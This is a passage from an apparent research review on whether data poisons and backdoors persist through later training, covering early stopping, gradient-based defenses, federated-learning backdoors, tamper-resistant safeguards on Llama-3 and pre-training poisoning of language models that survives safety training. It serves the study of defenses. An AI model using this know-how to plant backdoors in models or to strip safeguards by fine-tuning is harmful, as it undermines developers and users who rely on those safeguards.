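| Error-maximizing, 250 pixel updates | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Error-maximizing, 100 pixel updates | 45.0% | 11.6% |
| Error-minimizing, one pattern per image | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.6% | 11.6% |
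| Four random color patches, one pattern per class | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The poison in the top row is a copy of a leading attack by Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. The attacker does no unrolling, and instead makes 250 small updates to each image so that a fixed network trained on clean data misclassifies it. The victim's final accuracy was the lowest for any of the 25 poisons, but stopping at epoch 8 gave an accuracy seven times as high, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call the poison seven times less effective at that point. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. A clean ResNet-18 reached 94.6% in Fowl and colleagues' tests, so the poison still lowered the early-stopping victim's accuracy by about 37 points, or 43% of the drop at the end of training.

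Optimizing a poison to lower final accuracy can also weaken the attack against a defender who stops training early. Increasing the number of pixel updates from 100 to 250 lowered final accuracy by about 3 points but raised peak accuracy by 12. Four patches of random color for each class, which require no optimization, kept the network's accuracy below 25% throughout training.

How quickly the network learns a poison explains much of this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recorded the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5, and found that poisons that reached this point sooner tended to produce lower peak test accuracy. A network that quickly learns to recognize the added patterns can lower its loss without learning as much from the content of the images.

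In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared the gradient from batches of poisoned images with the gradient from the same images before poisoning. For Fowl and colleagues' poison, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the first three epochs, so the network was learning almost what it would have learned from clean images. It fell to about 0.06 in the fourth epoch. For error-minimizing noise, which the attacker crafts while the surrogate is training, the similarity was already slightly negative after one epoch. This fits the much lower peak for error-minimizing noise in the table, although the similarity fluctuated a lot between epochs.

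These results don't isolate the effect of the horizon. Fowl and colleagues' attack and the random patches both look ahead zero steps, yet their peak accuracies differ by more than 30 points. A more likely reason for the late effect is that the attacker crafts the images against a fully trained network, and a new network first has to learn the features that those images exploit. MetaPoison's surrogates come from the first part of training, so in this respect its poisons may work better against victims who stop training early.

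Peak test accuracy also assumes that the victim has clean validation images. If the victim validates on part of the poisoned dataset, accuracy on those images may keep rising as the network learns the poisons, and the victim would have no reason to stop at epoch 8. Peak accuracy is useless for targeted attacks, because they hardly change overall accuracy. An evaluator could instead report their success rate at every checkpoint that a victim might reasonably keep. Peak accuracy hasn't become standard even for whole-dataset poisons. Liu and colleagues still judge them by accuracy after 100 epochs, and note that the field has no agreed criterion.

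### Shorter training and removing poisons along the way

For poisons optimized against one target, the best evidence about training length comes from a study of a defense other than early stopping. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained undefended ResNet-18 networks on 100 CIFAR-10 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, which looks about one step ahead. The attack succeeded on 25% of the datasets in 40-epoch runs, with 92.5% test accuracy, and on 45% in 200-epoch runs, with 95.0% test accuracy.

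So the shorter run avoided almost half of the successful attacks and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The 40-epoch run had its own schedule, with learning rate cuts at epochs 25 and 35 instead of 100 and 150, so it isn't quite early stopping. A victim that stopped a 200-epoch run at epoch 40 would stop before the first cut, and the attack's success rate could be different. The comparison also includes only one horizon, so it doesn't show how a long-horizon attack would do in 40 epochs.

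Yang and colleagues propose continuing to train while removing poisons along the way. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, the defender compares the gradients that the training images produce near the network's output. In each class, the defender selects representative images and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. A representative with no other images assigned to it is isolated, and the defender drops it from the training set. The defender repeats this procedure every few epochs.

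The defense works because few of the poisons contribute to the attack's success. In one example with 500 gradient-matching poisons, Yang and colleagues found that about 8% were responsible for it. Within a few epochs, before the network began to misclassify the target, the gradients of these poisons moved away from those of their class and from each other. In the 200-epoch run, the mildest version of the defense cut the attack's success rate from 45% to about 2%, with test accuracy at 92.5%. Stricter versions cut the success rate to about 1%, but test accuracy fell below 90%.

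In the 40-epoch run with a 30-epoch warm-up, the victim trained on every poison for three-quarters of the run, yet the attack succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 25% without the defense. Those 30 epochs of poisoned training were evidently not enough on their own. Their effect may have been too weak, or the last ten epochs may have undone it, which raises the separate question of how well a poison's effect persists once training on it ends.

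Yang and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope, feature collision and a backdoor version of gradient matching, but not MetaPoison or anything with a longer horizon. An attacker who knew about the defense would want the effective poisons to have similar gradients throughout training, so that none of them became isolated. Yang and colleagues expect crafting such poisons to take too much computation to be practical, and they didn't try it. A one-step attack can't plan for isolation, since it develops over several epochs. An attacker who differentiates through a whole run could add a penalty when the poisons' gradients diverge, and Engstrom and colleagues have shown that differentiating through a run is feasible for a few thousand steps. The low success rates are therefore good evidence that the defense works against existing short-horizon poisons, but they don't measure how well it would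 work against poisons crafted to keep their gradients similar.

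## Short-horizon poisons and later fine-tuning on clean data

A developer who suspects that a model has learned from poisoned data can train it further on data they trust, which may gradually undo the poisons' effect. Many developers do the same without suspecting anything, for example when they train a language model on text scraped from the web and then fine-tune it on a smaller, carefully checked collection. In both cases, the poisons' effect has to last through training that contains no new poisons. From the two-weight example, we would expect short-horizon poisons to lose most of their effect during this training and long-horizon poisons to keep more.

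### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

MetaPoison's 100% success rate with about 25 poisons came from a different kind of fine-tuning, in which the fine-tuning data contained the poisons. Huang and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs, and the victims then continued training from those same weights on the poisoned data. Unlike feature collision, MetaPoison could succeed in this setting without blending a copy of the target into the poisons.

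This setting suits a two-step look-ahead. The attacker knows the victim's starting weights, so the poisons don't have to work on networks with other initial weights. The victim also trains on the poisons in every epoch until training stops, which renews any effect the clean images have undone.

Huang and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations before and after fine-tuning in a successful attack with five poisons. Fine-tuning moved the target across the boundary into the poisons' class, but the poisons did not sit on top of the target as they do in feature collision. Later fine-tuning on clean data would have to move the target back to undo the attack. The experiment did not include this step, so the 100% success rate is no evidence that the attack would survive it.

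### The clean phase missing from the objective

Suppose that the victim takes T steps on poisoned data and then F steps on clean data. Write $C_i$ for the matrix by which the i-th clean step passes on a displacement that it inherits. The exact metagradient is then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{T+F})^{\top}\;\underbrace{C_F \cdots C_1}_{\text{clean fine-tuning}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_T \cdots J_{t+1}\, B_t .$$

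The clean steps only change what is left of the old pushes and add no new ones, because the poisons are no longer in the data. MetaPoison's two-step gradient contains none of the matrices C, so two poisons can look equally good to the attacker even if clean fine-tuning would erase the effect of one and hardly change the effect of the other. (The second look-ahead step sometimes happens to use a batch without poisons, which amounts to one step of clean training, but a single epoch of clean fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has 400 steps.) If a defender found that clean fine-tuning removes the effect of MetaPoison's poisons, the result would apply only to poisons crafted without regard to clean fine-tuning.

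Lengthening the horizon to T doesn't bring the clean phase into the objective either. An attacker who differentiates through the whole poisoned run, as Engstrom and colleagues do, still leaves out the matrices C. In the two-weight example this attacker still did fairly well, because movement that builds up slowly under the training loss also fades slowly under it. But the example used the same loss in both phases. The loss for fine-tuning on different images or a different task could be steep in directions where the original loss was flat, and a poison that relied on those directions would fade quickly.

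### Anticipating other users' updates

The closest direct test comes from federated learning, in which many users train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few users, each of them trains it on their own data, and the server averages the models they send back. A malicious user can send back a model with a backdoor, but later updates from honest users, which are comparable to clean fine-tuning, tend to erase it.

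Earlier attacks of this kind optimized only the immediate effect of the malicious update. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) has the attacker simulate later training rounds as well. The attacker averages the malicious update with simulated honest ones, simulates k − 1 further rounds without any malicious contribution, and measures the loss on backdoored and ordinary examples after each round. The attacker then differentiates the sum of these losses with respect to the malicious update. The attacker simulates only some of the other users, using its own clean data because theirs is private.

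In the main experiments, 100 users trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over 2,000 rounds, with ten updates per round. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, supplying 0.5% of all updates. The server limited the size of every update so that no single user could outweigh the rest. The last 1,500 rounds were clean.

In the run that Wen and colleagues plot, the backdoor from the attack with anticipation still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for the attack without it. Each figure in the table is the backdoor's success rate averaged over the period after the attacker's last update, and then over five runs. The two language tasks used small networks, and the attacker had 50 opportunities to attack on Reddit and 100 on Sentiment140.

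| Task | Steps anticipated | Without anticipation | With anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes spread unevenly over users | 9 | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, classes spread evenly | 9 | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, predicting the next word | 3 | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, judging the tone of tweets | 2 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The gain from anticipation was smallest on the task where the attacker anticipated only two steps. There, anticipation raised the average success rate by about 13 points when Wen and colleagues counted from the attacker's first update, but by only 3 points when they counted from the last. Anticipating two steps apparently helped to plant the backdoor but did little to preserve it. Short-horizon bias would produce this result, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute it to the number of steps.

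Wen and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 3 to 11 on a single task, the uneven CIFAR-10 split. With more steps, the attacker planted the backdoor faster. The backdoor lasted best with nine steps, although the difference between nine and eleven could be chance. Measuring the loss only after the last simulated step, instead of adding it up over all of them, gave the most durable backdoor among the variants they compared, but it took longer to plant. An attacker may therefore have to trade early success against persistence, even at a fixed horizon. MetaPoison's released code averages the loss over both look-ahead steps, which favours early success.

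Simulating nine steps improved survival over 1,500 real rounds, so a horizon much shorter than the clean phase can still help. A few steps may be enough to show which parts of an update other users quickly overwrite. However, the simulation has to resemble those users' training. The attack still worked well with only 100 real images for the simulation, but random noise in place of other users' images was not good enough.

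Part of the gain may come from the backdoor starting out stronger rather than fading more slowly, since a stronger backdoor can outlast a weaker one even if both fade at the same rate. But Wen and colleagues report slower fading in the plotted run. The gains were also smaller when the attacker could contribute in every round of the attack period, which left the backdoor less time to fade between attacks.

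The attacker in these experiments controls model updates, not training data, so the results are limited evidence about poisons. At each opportunity, this attacker receives the current model and can move any of its weights in any direction, up to the size limit. MetaPoison's attacker never sees the victim model and can only influence its weights through the training gradients of faintly altered images. Such images may be unable to push the weights in the most durable directions. MetaPoison's poisons would plausibly last longer if their objective included training steps on clean data, but we can't estimate how much longer from Wen and colleagues' figures.

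### Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

AI developers that publish a language model's weights face a similar problem with the roles reversed, because anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Like a poisoning attacker, the developer wants an effect of its own training to survive later training by someone else.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards withstand later fine-tuning by simulating it in advance. One aim was to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight language model, from answering questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. At each of 750 updates, they simulated 64 steps of fine-tuning meant to recover this knowledge, measured how well the safeguard held up along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to make it hold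 up better.

The method assumes that a small change to the starting weights stays the same through all 64 steps, rather than differentiating through them. This amounts to replacing every step matrix J with the identity. The method measures the loss late, as a long-horizon method would, but ignores how training shrinks or rotates the change.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the biology safeguard with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, which lasted 500 steps by default. Afterwards the model answered 35.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly on average. Guessing would give 25%, and the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With the best of the other methods compared, accuracy returned to 61.3%. Resistance learned over 64 simulated steps largely held over a run about eight times as long. The safeguard also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

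They also tried simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and attacked each of the resulting models for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulation, the longer the safeguard held. This is a direct test of how the horizon affects persistence, but the persistence of a safeguard rather than of a poison's effect.

The results at 1,000 steps were less reliable than they first appeared. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-evaluated the safeguard later in 2024 and found that its resistance at that length depended on the order in which the fine-tuning data was shuffled. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this in a revised version of their paper and traced their original result to a fault in the data loader, which had not applied their random seeds. As a result, their tests had used only shuffling orders that also occurred in the simulations. After the fix, five repeats of one attack gave closely matching results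 for 500 steps and then diverged.

This resembles the failure of poisons crafted on a single surrogate, which work only in training runs like the one they came from. It doesn't show that 64 steps were too few, because safeguards built without simulating any fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed. RepNoise, for example, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text look like noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that at a certain learning rate the safeguard survived three epochs of fine-tuning with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for three seeds of RepNoise after a 20-epoch fine-tuning attack, where lower is safer. Judged on the first seed alone, RepNoise would have looked better than the paper's own method,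 which had a higher average safety score and varied far less.

The safeguard was less resistant to kinds of fine-tuning that had not been simulated. The simulations for an early version left out attacks that train on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards. Two such attacks of 500 steps brought accuracy on the hazardous biology questions back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%. The final safeguard was still weaker against some learning rates outside the simulated range and against methods that train only a small set of added weights. The choice of simulated attacks therefore mattered at least as much as their length.

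The choice of loss mattered too. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss during simulated fine-tuning, the resulting model's loss rose sharply in the first few steps but was low later. Rewarding uncertain (high-entropy) predictions instead fixed this. A horizon of 64 steps evidently did not guarantee a lasting effect, because the optimizer could satisfy the first objective with a temporary rise in loss.

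One of their tests comes closer to ordinary clean fine-tuning. After two epochs on economics texts, accuracy on economics questions rose by five points, while accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They give no figure for a safeguard trained without simulations, which might have resisted this fine-tuning just as well.

### Persistence without any look-ahead

Attackers can also make an effect last without simulating later training. In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, so a backdoor planted during the first task has to survive training on all the later ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three standard backdoors in a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. All three failed after two or three further tasks.

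Guo and colleagues then designed an attack that puts the backdoor into weights that later tasks hardly change. The attacker controls the training of one task and can't observe the later ones, so the attack selects the neurons that matter most to that task. In one test, 200 such neurons changed by 0.05 on average during later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen ones. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% for most combinations of network, dataset and learning method, and never fell below 82%. This attacker interferes with the training procedure, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only alter data.

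The result differs from the two-weight example because the later tasks have their own losses. Guo and colleagues measure importance by the curvature of the first task's loss, so their attack uses steep directions, which recover fastest in the example. But the later tasks relied on largely separate sets of neurons, and several of the learning methods also discourage changes to weights that mattered earlier. The curvature of the loss in the later training determines how long a displacement lasts, and an attacker who unrolls only the poisoned run never measures it.

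In federated learning, the design of the trigger alone can make a large difference to how well a backdoor persists. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), malicious users trained on different combinations of the trigger's parts, without simulating any later rounds. On three image datasets, the success rate 120 rounds after the attack was 34.9%, 8.8% and 56.8% higher than that of an earlier distributed attack.

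The strongest counter-evidence comes from language models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. These documents were simple made-up chats showing the behavior the attacker wanted, written without any gradient-based crafting. The researchers then trained the models on clean data in two stages, for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with unpoisoned models given the same training.

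| Attack | Trigger needed | Measurable effect after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Yes, in models with more than a billion weights |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favoring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Yes |

Poisons can evidently survive clean training that no one designed them to survive, possibly because of their volume. Even 0.1% of the training data was 100 million tokens, and the gibberish attack persisted at a hundredth of that amount. Zhang and colleagues mostly could not measure how well the attacks worked before the clean training, so a larger volume may have made the behavior more durable or just stronger to begin with.

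Another explanation is that clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in it. Wen and colleagues make a related point about federated learning, where backdoors that affect only unusual inputs last longer because honest users' data has little influence on predictions for those inputs. But the trigger's rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the attack on harmful requests also had a trigger and failed, while the attack on beliefs had none and persisted. The difference may be whether the clean data trains the model directly against the behavior. Safety training consists largely of examples of how to respond to harmful requests, whereas few conversations compare two brands of printer. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the attack on harmful requests failed because their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. These models often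 produced nonsense when the trigger was present, so the clean training hadn't removed every trace of the poison.

A newer study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), found much less persistence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 10,000 examples, 90 or 180 of them poisoned. Alignment training on 50 to 100 clean examples then greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open model, alignment training reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow instructions. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors implanted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data survived safety training. The amount of malicious data may partly explain the difference, but the models and the behaviors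 also differed.

If contradictory clean data weakens a poison this much, MetaPoison's targeted attack is unlikely to survive clean fine-tuning at any horizon. Its target is an ordinary photograph of a bird, and clean fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 would include thousands of correctly labeled birds. A longer horizon could help the attacker find changes to the model that these images correct slowly, but there may be few such changes.

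### The missing comparison

There may be no study that varied K while crafting poisons and then measured how well they survived clean fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues varied K from 1 to 12, and Thrush and colleagues varied the horizon of their metagradients from 1 to 96, but neither group reports a clean phase afterwards. Recent work on language models has had little reason to try this, because attackers hardly need metagradients to plant a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which examines how backdoors persist through later stages of training, deliberately uses an ordinary phrase as its trigger. With 90 poisoned examples among 24,500, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time before those later stages.

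The test proposed earlier for evaluators, which compares poisons crafted at K = 2 and K = T, could fill the gap if it also included an attacker who unrolls the poisoned run and some clean steps after it. If this third attacker's poisons outlasted the two-step ones but those crafted at K = T did not, the cause of the two-step poisons' shorter life would be the missing clean phase, not the short horizon as such. The evaluator would record each attack's success before and after clean fine-tuning, since a stronger attack can look more durable than it is. The fine-tuning should also run for longer than the attacker simulated, with new shuffling orders and other learning rates, both on data that contains images like the target and on data that doesn't.
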